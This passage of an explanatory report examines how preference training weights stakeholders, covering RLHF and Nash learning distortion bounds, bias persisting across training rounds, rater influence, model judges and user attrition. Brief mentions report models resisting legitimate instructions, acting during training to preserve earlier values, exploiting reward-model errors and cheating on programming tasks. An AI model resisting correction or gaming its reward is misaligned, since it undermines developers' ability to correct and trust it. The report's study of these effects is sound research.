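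Training that reached its optimum would produce the jump from 2% to 98%, but real training may stop short. A real reward model also scores millions of answers with one set of parameters, so changing the score of one answer affects the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. Experiments still show the expected pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences about film reviews from a majority that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

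### How much average benefit is lost

A method can favour one side and still serve people fairly well overall. Gölz and colleagues measure the overall loss with a method's distortion. They divide the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve by the average utility of the model the method produces, and take the worst case over possible populations. Utility is how much a user values an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users could get half the benefit they might have had.

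The bounds depend on k, which measures how consistently people choose. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the price of drift.) A user picks answer A over B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−k × difference in utility)). Someone who picks the worst possible answer over the best one in 1% of comparisons has a k of about 4.6.

If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)), which is about 2.34 for k = 4.6. To see why, suppose 10% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 90% value the special answer at 0 and all others at about 0.05. The 10% almost always pick the special answer and the rest pick it slightly less than half the time, so it wins exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another, so the data can't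 be used to identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.1 and that of the others only 0.043. Anyone who thinks that weights should follow stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey do, would want the method to find that answer, but it can't do so however much data of this kind it has.

Nash learning from human feedback, which *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced, matches this limit. It does without scores and looks for a model whose answers no rival model's answers would beat on average. These are Gölz and colleagues' guarantees, with figures for k = 4.6:

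| Method | Distortion with free choice of answers | Distortion when the model must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | above 2.34, at most 5.5 | can grow exponentially with k, and without limit under some ways of sampling pairs |

RLHF does so much worse near the reference model because of which comparisons the developer samples. In Gölz and colleagues' example, answer C appears in most of the comparisons, but the reference model almost never produces it. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how each does against C. A tiny minority loves B, while the majority likes C best and mildly prefers A to B. The minority's strong preference makes B beat C slightly more often than A does, so B scores higher than A. The model can't move far enough from the reference model to use C, so it produces B, which hardly anyone wants. A different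 selection of pairs would have shown that most people prefer A to B.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favourable to RLHF. It shares one author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. It shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers sampled for comparison and those the reference model tends to give. If RLHF caps extreme rewards, its distortion in a representative range of settings grows only with k times the logarithm of the mismatch, so when an answer is a thousand times more common in the comparisons than in the reference model, k is multiplied by about 7. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. RLHF therefore seems usually to serve average users tolerably well, provided that the developer asks raters about answers the model might actually give.

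Distortion can be low even when the weights are wrong, because it measures the average over the population that supplied the comparisons. If that pool is 4 to 1 in the company's favour, even a perfect method will reflect that imbalance. Nash learning is also sensitive to small excesses in support. Kim and colleagues point out that, without a penalty for drift, both it and RLHF give the whole outcome to whichever of two answers has slightly more than half the support. A penalty softens this effect in Nash learning too. With a penalty weight of 0.05 and two answers that start out equally likely, its use of the company's answer would go from 27% to 73% as support rises from 45% to 55%.

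### Methods that keep groups apart, and their costs

A developer can stop small excesses from becoming large ones by training the model to give answers in proportion to raters' preferences. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts that the developer can set separately, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model close to the reference model. At one setting, the model gives an answer 55% of the time if 55% of raters prefer it, apart from any bias in the reference model. In practice, they got the best results between that setting and ordinary training, because answers got worse when they pushed variety too far.

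Kim and colleagues get near-proportional answers without knowing who belongs to which group. If an answer wins only 30% of its comparisons against its strongest rival, at most 30% of people can rank it first, and their method sets each answer's probability in proportion to that ceiling. In the film test, people preferred the method's recommendation to a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, against 78% for RLHF. But the method gave every film a chance of being recommended that was at least about half the share of people who ranked it first, whereas RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance. With a language model that answered questions about favourite colours, the win rates were 62% and 86%. The gap nearly disappeared in a more realistic test of answers for users with different levels of expertise (76% against 77%), although noise in their classification of those answers may have hidden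 some of it.

Proportional methods don't correct overrepresentation in the rater pool. If raters who prefer the company's answer outnumber the others 4 to 1, the AI would still give that answer 80% of the time. But these methods keep each group's effective weight close to its share of the raters, so each step toward a fairer pool has a visible effect.

Chakraborty and colleagues try to protect the worst-off group instead. Their method sorts raters into clusters by their choices, fits a reward model to each cluster, and trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever cluster does worst. A company could then supply 80% of the comparisons and still count as only one group. However, this method lowers the average reward. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a policy that helps each member of the majority by some amount and harms each member of a minority by the same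 amount. If the minority is a tenth of the population and the amount is 10 points, rejecting the policy to protect the minority lowers the average by 8 points. The method also protects any group that does badly, however small or well funded. If the company's own staff form the worst-off cluster, training will favour them over millions of users, so whoever defines the groups is also setting weights.

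Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues conclude in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that a model everyone must share should maximise the average reward across types of user, the kind of weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi's theorem supports. Ordinary pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can be enough, under mild conditions, to work out how preferences vary across the pool. The extra comparison costs little to collect, but the developer has to record which comparisons came from the same person.

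Methods that distinguish between groups or individuals need more data and accurate labels. In a simulation of a hopping robot, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reports that a separate reward for each group worked best when each user gave 10 to 50 labels, and a separate reward for each individual worked best at 500. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that group-aware training raised accuracy on film preferences from 71.9% to 75.7%. The gain shrank as the researchers replaced more of the group labels with random ones, and disappeared when all were random.

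The strongest guarantees so far come from giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use what a chatbot knows about its account holders to train one model that adapts to the user's groups, which may overlap. With enough data, every group gets the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. The developer has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, and halving a group's size about doubles the total number of raters needed for the same precision. Personalised answers also can't settle a decision that affects everyone. If an AI has to choose where to build a factory, the company and the public will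 get the same factory, and its location will depend on the weights someone has given their interests.

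## Whether later training overwrites what earlier training set

Later training can reverse a bias that earlier training gave a model, but ordinary training often leaves much of it in place. New training often starts from a model that already favors the company over the public, so even if all the new ratings give the two equal weight, they may not reduce that bias at all.

### How shifts add up over several rounds

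At its optimum, preference optimisation multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(reward gap / β), where β sets the penalty for drift. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, therefore changes by addition:

new log-odds = reference log-odds + reward gap / β

At log-odds of 0, the company's answer and the public's are equally likely. At +3, the company's answer is about 20 times as likely as the public's.

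Suppose a model's log-odds of giving the company's answer over the alternative start at 0, and a first round of training on company-leaning ratings raises them to +3. The developers then use this model as the reference for a correction that shifts the log-odds by −1. That leaves them at +2, so the model is still about 7 times as likely to give the company's answer as the alternative. Two more corrections of the same size would bring them back to 0. With β = 0.1, the shift of +3 would come from a pool in which 57% of raters prefer the company's answer, and each shift of −1 from a pool in which 47.5% do.

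If the developers replace the 57% pool with a balanced one, new rounds don't change the log-odds, so the model is still at 20 to 1 after ten more rounds. To undo the early shift, they need ratings that favour the public, just as the public needed more than half the weight in the second decade to make up for the first.

If the developers keep the same raters, the majority answer's frequency rises further above its actual support. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that several rounds of training, each using the previous round's model as its reference, have the same optimum as one round with the KL penalty β divided by the number of rounds. At β = 0.1, an answer with 55% support appears 88% of the time after one round and 98% after two, even though the raters' preferences haven't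 changed.

Real training doesn't follow this algebra exactly. When Ackermann and colleagues lowered β directly, they could not match the results of resetting the reference, which raised one small model's win rate on a summarising task from 62% to 78%. They also note that some recent developers drop the penalty for tasks with checkable answers. Without a penalty, the formula no longer ties a model to its predecessor, but training still starts from that predecessor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the model produces answers and learns from the rewards they get. The model therefore has few chances to learn from an answer that early training made rare. At log-odds of +10, the public's answer comes up about once in 22,000 tries.

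### Restarting from an earlier model

Developers can also restart from the model as it was before the first round. This removes the +3, so the outcome depends only on the new ratings. The correction of −1 would then overshoot, making the public's answer 2.7 times as likely as the company's, so a developer who restarts should use a balanced pool.

Keeping the original model as the reference has the same effect at the optimum, even if training continues from the latest model. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) contrasts this with updating the reference every round, which limits how much the model changes in each round but lets small changes add up to a large one.

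Restarting helps only if the excess arose after the restart point. Suppose the company's staff wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and this put the model at +3 before any rater saw it. If developers restart from that model each time, a correction of −1 always leaves it at +2. Repeating the correction three times no longer cancels the excess, because each restart discards the previous correction. The developers need to either make one correction of −3 or redo the fine-tuning.

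Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied overoptimisation, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward model. They simulated four rounds of training, using a large reward model in place of human raters, and compared restarting each round from the fine-tuned model with continuing from the previous round's model. Restarting was the most reliable approach. Models that continued often failed to recover from early mistakes, partly because long training had narrowed the range of answers they gave. The simulation had no rival groups of raters, but a narrow range of answers would also make it harder to correct excess weight given to a funder.

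Wolf and colleagues got their best results when they restarted the model and trained each new reward model on the ratings from every round so far. This gives developers a good technical reason to keep old ratings, which preserve the old weights. Suppose the first round's raters favour the company 4 to 1, three later rounds of the same size are evenly split, and all raters choose their own side's answer. Then 57.5% of the combined ratings still favour the company. If the two answers start out equally likely and β = 0.05, the model gives the company's answer more than 99% of the time.

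A simulation in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) shows a milder form of the same effect. Some learners spent 2,000 generations in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task, then 20,000 in one where they could learn human constraints. Those that kept replaying all their old data still broke the constraints about 10% of the time, and the early period made up about 9% of their experience.

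### Which stage sets a model's values

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each stage of real training moves a model, which the algebra can't show. The researchers repeatedly tested four openly available models during training, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. For supervised fine-tuning they used either WildChat, about 256,000 examples from real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, about 47,000 examples written by a language model.

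The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The researchers took them from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries and kept only questions that people answer differently depending on their values. Each model answered every question five times at each checkpoint. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

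Fine-tuning changed the models' stances early and sometimes by a lot. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, that probability rose by only 0.01, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts match the leanings of the datasets. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral, many of them refusals by the original chatbot, and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these leanings were a side effect.

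The researchers then applied preference optimisation with two popular datasets of comparisons. They tried PPO (which trains against a reward model with a penalty for drift), DPO, and SimPO (which uses no reference model). They describe the changes as minimal. Many were, but on climate change, support for action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, and on immigration, support rose by 0.18 under SimPO. The 0.27 shift is about 70% as large as the shift on immigration from fine-tuning on WildChat.

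Bhatia and colleagues explain the small shifts by the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style, so they carried little information about values. To test this explanation, the researchers had a model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other the opposing answer was. The table gives the change in the probability of the preferred stance for the smaller Llama model, after fine-tuning on WildChat:

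| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

Preference optimisation can therefore override what fine-tuning set, given answers that differ on the point at issue and a method that moves the model far enough. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. But they also ran DPO with a learning rate twenty times PPO's, which may account for some of the difference. PPO's stability wasn't universal either. For the same Llama model after fine-tuning on Alpaca, the paper reports that PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54, against 0.06 after WildChat. (It prints the same Alpaca figures for a Qwen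 model, so one of the two sets is probably an error.)

A company that switches to a balanced pool of raters but still asks them to compare two polite, similar answers should expect little change. If both answers recommend the company's own product, the raters can't choose one that recommends a competitor's.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning is important in much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two sets of versions behaved very similarly in tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on programming tasks and choices in dilemmas. The researchers limit the claim to Gemini, and their comparison can't show whether later training stages could have changed this behaviour if Google had designed them to.

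Deleting the training examples that show an unwanted trait may not be enough to keep the trait out of a model. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that filtering such examples out of Gemini's fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. A company that removed every answer openly favouring its interests might still end up with a model that favours them.

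### What a reward model inherits

Old values can still carry over through the reward model after developers restart the language model and collect new ratings. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the reward model keeps some of that model's preferences.

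One study examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Google's Gemma. The prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and its 54 variations included asking for the worst. The study compared the scores that the reward models gave to words from two lists validated by psychologists. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and the other covers communion, meaning relationships ("love", "family"). Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher scores to agency words, and Gemma-based ones to communion words. The underlying language models differed in the same way, even immediately after pretraining.

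The ten reward models came from several developers, so the researchers also trained their own, using the same comparisons and settings for a Llama model and a Gemma model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. In further runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 comparisons to overcome the difference. A reward model built on Qwen leaned even further toward communion than Gemma's, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons.

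A large gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too, so this result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would fail to close the gap in ordinary training. Christian and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sonia Murthy and colleagues that also found that gaps narrow without closing.

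These comparisons were general-purpose data, not chosen to change how a model ranks love against freedom. Another experiment in the same paper suggests how much targeting matters. To test their measuring method, the researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer with words such as "obedience" and "duty", using 50 passes over 360 examples. The model then answered every held-out test question with one of the ten chosen words. Those questions closely resembled the training ones, and this was a language model rather than a reward model, so 360 and 100,000 aren't directly comparable. But a correction aimed at a known leaning may need far less data than a general one.

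### How easily fine-tuning changes values

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a little data can change a model's values. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers that were mostly factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation. One set gave right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, without naming any party or politician. Training on this set also moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left. The effect also appeared with Gemma 3 and persisted when the researchers mixed in neutral data. Accuracy on a test of school mathematics stayed within 1 percentage point of the original, so a company that checked only the model's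 abilities would have missed the change.

Some of this was a general loss of restraint. On questions designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, the right-leaning economics model scored 0.28 for extremity, against 0.09 for the original GPT-4.1. On the equivalent left-wing questions, its score also rose, from 0.11 to 0.31.

Other studies also find that it's easier to change a model's political answers than to move them in a chosen direction. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on everyday language tasks, such as summarising, significantly changed their scores on political questionnaires. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to favour coastal or southern American teams changed their political answers, but not toward the politics people associate with either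 region. Some of the change may have come from the models answering incoherently.

Developers can still steer a model's traits deliberately. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents stating that Gemini has certain traits, then on example conversations that display them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training examples.

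The ease of fine-tuning helps whoever trains the model last. If 200 well-chosen answers can remove a leaning toward the company, another 200 might restore it. Those answers could be part of an ordinary business dataset, without anyone intending to change how much weight the model gives each stakeholder.

Values set in pretraining seem harder to change than those set in fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning rapidly erases earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. The main source for this view is *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which found that training models back toward an earlier state was easier than training them forward in every model and dataset tested. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that pretraining has more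 influence because a model has seen vastly more pretraining text than alignment data. On this theory, the further alignment has moved a model, the faster it reverts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested for this reversion after harmless further training and found none, though it also supports the view that values set in pretraining last.

If this is right, a funder's excess weight would fade fairly easily if it came from fine-tuning but would be hard to remove if it came from pretraining. A single funder probably has more control over a few thousand example answers than over a large part of the world's text, though one that owns a major publisher or social network might influence both.

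Part of a leaning can remain in a model's internal representations after it fades from the model's answers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after other training has weakened an earlier alignment, models relearn it much faster than they first learned it. In *Representational Inertia* (2026), researchers reversed fine-tuned behaviour by feeding a model internal representations from its predecessor. Even after a correction that seems complete, a little data favouring the company might therefore restore the company's excess weight faster than the original data created it.

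How long a value lasts also depends on the training method and on the value. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares two models after the same harmful fine-tuning. The score on one alignment test fell by 0.36 in a model without reinforcement learning and by 0.08 in one that had been rewarded for beneficial traits during reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show whether rewarding those traits made the difference or whether any large amount of reinforcement learning would have had the same effect. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky" because models resisted legitimate instructions on some decisions but not others. Further fine-tuning sometimes increased the resistance. Models have also sometimes acted during training in ways that preserve their earlier values.

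### From inherited values to a funder's weight

These studies measured stances on public issues, preferences between words, political leanings and safety, not the weight given to a funder. Applying them to the 4 to 1 example requires several assumptions.

One is that the excess is a learned tendency in the model. If it comes from a line in the system's instructions or an explicit formula, like the one with weights of 4 and 1, the developers can change it in minutes without any training, and the evidence about persistence through training doesn't apply.

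We also have to assume that a leaning toward a company behaves like a leaning on immigration or abortion. It could be easier to change, because less of the pretraining text supports it, or it could last longer, because later training may rarely include questions that set the company's interests against the public's. The experiments with answers written to order suggest that developers could change such a leaning with suitable comparisons, but they would first have to know it existed.

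Finally, β also affects the model's answers, so they can change even when the stakeholder weights don't. If the model gives the company's answer 98% of the time before later training and 88% after, the pool of raters may have become fairer, or the developers may have doubled β from 0.05 to 0.1 and retrained from the same starting point with the same raters. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train a model on a pool with a known 4 to 1 split, retrain it on a balanced one, and keep every other setting fixed.

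## How a deployed model changes the people and data used to correct it

A deployed model can affect the data that its developers later use to correct it. It can change the opinions of users and raters, whose judgments then train its successor. It can write some of the successor's training data or judge the successor's answers. It can also drive away people it serves badly, so fewer of their views reach the next round of training. When developers collect new data about what people want, they may therefore be partly measuring the effects of the earlier stakeholder weights.

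### Users and raters who adopt the model's views

Imagine a chatbot that leans toward the company that funded it. On some question, 45% of the public prefers the company's answer before the chatbot's release, and 55% does after a few years of reading the chatbot's arguments. The developers then recruit a perfectly representative pool of raters. With β at 0.05, as in the earlier example, the change from 45% to 55% raises the next model's use of the company's answer from 2% to 98%. The company's early excess weight has persisted through the raters' opinions, even though the pool represents the public accurately.

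Models can change people's minds. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a conversation with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 12.5 points compared with a control group, and a single tailored message lowered it by about 10. Such influence is not inherently harmful, since in this case it corrected errors.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested whether model-written arguments also shift the judgments of raters. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, half of them on social situations and half on general knowledge, and picked one correct and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. Raters then scored each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one or both arguments. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with earlier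 ratings of the same answers without arguments. The table gives the change in the average rating, with social questions first and general knowledge second:

| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

Arguments against an answer had the largest effects, although they offered no new evidence. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct ones seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that raters took a defence of something obvious as a sign that it was open to doubt. A company therefore can't assume that its model's arguments will push raters in the intended direction. The experiment measured only immediate reactions to common-sense questions, and nobody trained a model on the shifted ratings.

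Hiring more raters would not remove a shift in judgment that they all share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose this as an untested hypothesis about stressful working conditions. The same reasoning would apply to a shift caused by all the raters using the same chatbot. Users' reactions can also be used in training without paid raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on which answers from the Meta AI chatbot users marked with a "Love" reaction.

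### How mutual trust could lock in early errors

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the whole loop between an AI and its users. One AI and a number of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each of them makes a noisy measurement in every round. The people report their current estimates and how certain they are. The AI combines the reports, counting each person's certainty at a fraction λ₁ of its stated value, and announces the result. People then combine the announcement with their own measurements, counting the AI's certainty at a fraction λ₂.

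The trouble is that people treat the announcement as independent evidence, when it already contains their own earlier reports. They count the same evidence twice and report it back with more certainty, and the AI counts it again. Qiu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on a threshold:

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below the threshold, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. Above it, the chance of this is zero, because the recycled certainty grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round. Random errors in the earliest measurements then outweigh everything people observe later. With 100 people, the threshold is exceeded if λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1.

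That condition would be easy to satisfy with millions of users only if the AI treated their reports as separate pieces of evidence that add up. If the AI averages the reports instead, λ₁ is 1 divided by the number of people, and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to treat the AI as more certain than it says it is. Ordinary preference training seems closer to averaging, since it responds to the share of raters who prefer an answer and not to their number. The model is also about facts, whereas stakeholder weights have no true value that people could measure. A funder's early influence on the AI's announcements could still circulate in the same way.

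Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each starting with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. Another copy, acting as an expert authority, summarised the group's opinions and sent the summary back to the group. On all four topics the group converged near one end of the range. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, language models may be poor substitutes for people here. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with simulated versions given the same starting opinions and comments, and found that the models struggled to reproduce how the people's beliefs changed.

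Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. After each of three model updates, the trend turned downward on the main measure, though other measures gave mixed results for one update.

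The researchers then followed the heaviest users individually, controlling for date, language and other factors. On the main measure, each update was associated with a drop in variety of about 0.11 standard deviations of the variation left after these controls, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Two of the other five measures showed a significant drop of the same size, and the remaining three showed drops of 0.04 or less.

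This is weak evidence of a loop. An update changes a model's abilities as well as its training data, so people may have started to use it for different things. Variety of subject matter also differs from variety of opinion, since a thousand users could all discuss abortion and disagree about it. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments. Even if they are right about the cause, we can't tell from the data whose views gained, so we learn little about a funder's weight.

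### Models that teach and judge their successors

A model's bias can also carry over to its successor without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the developers get half their new comparisons from a balanced pool of people and half from the old model, which picks the company's answer 80% of the time. The company's answer is then preferred in 65% of the combined data, and with a low β the new model will almost always give it.

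*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that model judges favour models trained on their own output. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between these "students". The researchers scored the bias by how much higher a student's win rate was when its own teacher judged than on average across two judges. For example, if each of two judges gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other's student 38%, each student would average 50%, and the score would be 24% because 62 is 24% higher than 50.

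| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama do not necessarily show an absence of bias, because the score compares the judges only with each other, and two judges with the same bias would also score zero. Li and colleagues found that the favouritism increased with the share of the student's training data that came from its teacher, and that it was strongest on subjective questions, where stakeholder weights matter most. It also occurred when the teacher and the judge were different models from the same family. A developer who replaces last year's judge with a newer version may therefore keep much of the old judge's bias.

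A larger judge isn't necessarily more neutral either. Christian and colleagues found the difference in values between Llama and Gemma in all 21 pairings of models of different sizes, and it generally widened as the models got larger.

Removing openly biased text may not stop the transfer either. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. Student models trained on these numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, so the risk may be lower when developers train the whole model.

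### When badly served users leave

Take a service whose users are 60% company-leaning and 40% public-leaning. In each round of training, it keeps 95% of the first group and 85% of the second, and nobody new joins. The ratio between the groups starts at 1.5 and grows by a factor of 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, every round. After ten rounds it is

1.5 × (0.95/0.85)¹⁰ ≈ 4.6

so company-leaning users are about 82% of those who remain. Out of every 100 original users, 36 company-leaning and 8 public-leaning ones are left. If the developers train on feedback from whoever is still there, a moderate excess has grown past 4 to 1 without any change in the rules.

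The developers now make one correction, counting each remaining public-leaning user about 4.6 times to give the groups equal weight. If they keep this multiplier and retention stays unequal, the company-leaning group's weight climbs to 64% after five rounds and 75% after ten, and returns to 82% by the fourteenth. If they use the multiplier for only one round, that group's weight rises to 84% in the next. To keep the weights equal, they would have to raise the multiplier by about 12% every round. After ten more rounds, each public-leaning user would count almost 14 times, and fewer than 2 of the original 40 would be left to represent the rest.

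New users limit the imbalance between the groups. If equal numbers from each group join every round, the ratio settles at 3 to 1 whether the original split was 60 to 40 or anything else, because the second group loses members at three times the rate of the first. New users help less if people attract others like themselves. A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) assumes they do, setting each new user's chance of coming from a group equal to that group's current share.

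These examples hold retention fixed, but it may depend on how well the model serves each group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues analysed this case in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). Ordinary training minimises average error, so it favours the larger group. The smaller group gets worse service, so more of its members leave, and the next model serves those who remain even worse.

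In one of the paper's examples, one group wants the answer −1, the other wants +1, and training picks the average of what current users want. With equal groups, the answer is 0 and both groups lose members at the same rate. With a 51 to 49 split, the answer moves slightly toward the larger group, which then keeps 38% of its members while the smaller keeps 35%. Even if equal numbers of new users join each group, the split widens a little every round until the model gives the larger group almost exactly what it wants. In a simulation of a different task, although two groups started with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, chance differences between them grew, and after 500 rounds one group had almost vanished from the data.

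Hashimoto and colleagues proposed giving extra weight to the examples on which the model does worst, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. They tested this on an autocomplete system with 1,000 people, who copied tweets in either African-American or Standard American English and then reported whether they would keep using the system. Among those who copied African-American English tweets, the method raised the share who would keep using it from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the other group. The researchers simulated the long-run effects from these answers because a real trial over many rounds would have been too expensive.

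Later work shows that corrections have to address why people leave. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) prove that if a system treats a group better as its share grows, and the service starts nearly empty, then once a group's share begins to fall it keeps falling. This can happen even under common fairness rules, such as approving equal proportions of each group for loans. If people leave because of the system's mistakes, equal approval rates won't keep them. In the 60 to 40 example, equal weights would stop the drift only if they also made public-leaning users as likely to stay as the others.

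Waiting also makes a correction harder. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested Chakraborty and colleagues' method for protecting the worst-off group. As the minority's share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, its score dropped by 12% under that method and by about 6% under the paper's own method. Both losses are fairly small, but neither method could learn the preferences of a group that had left completely.

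### What can break the loops

Adding data from outside the loop is the best-supported remedy. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a model that trains on the outputs users select, while users' tastes drift toward what it produces. Without outside data, an option with a large enough early lead takes over. In a test with an image generator, the share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred aeroplanes, and cats took over instead when users initially preferred cats. With 90% outside data, each of the ten kinds of picture stayed near 10%, whichever users preferred at the start.

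A lot of outside data may be needed. Wei and colleagues' proof that the starting point stops mattering applies only when more than five-sixths of the data are from outside. Less may help in practice. With half the data from outside, four kinds of picture the researchers wanted to protect ended at 6% to 8% each. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) calls mixing in real data a partial remedy and proposes alternating between conflicting preferences in successive rounds of training.

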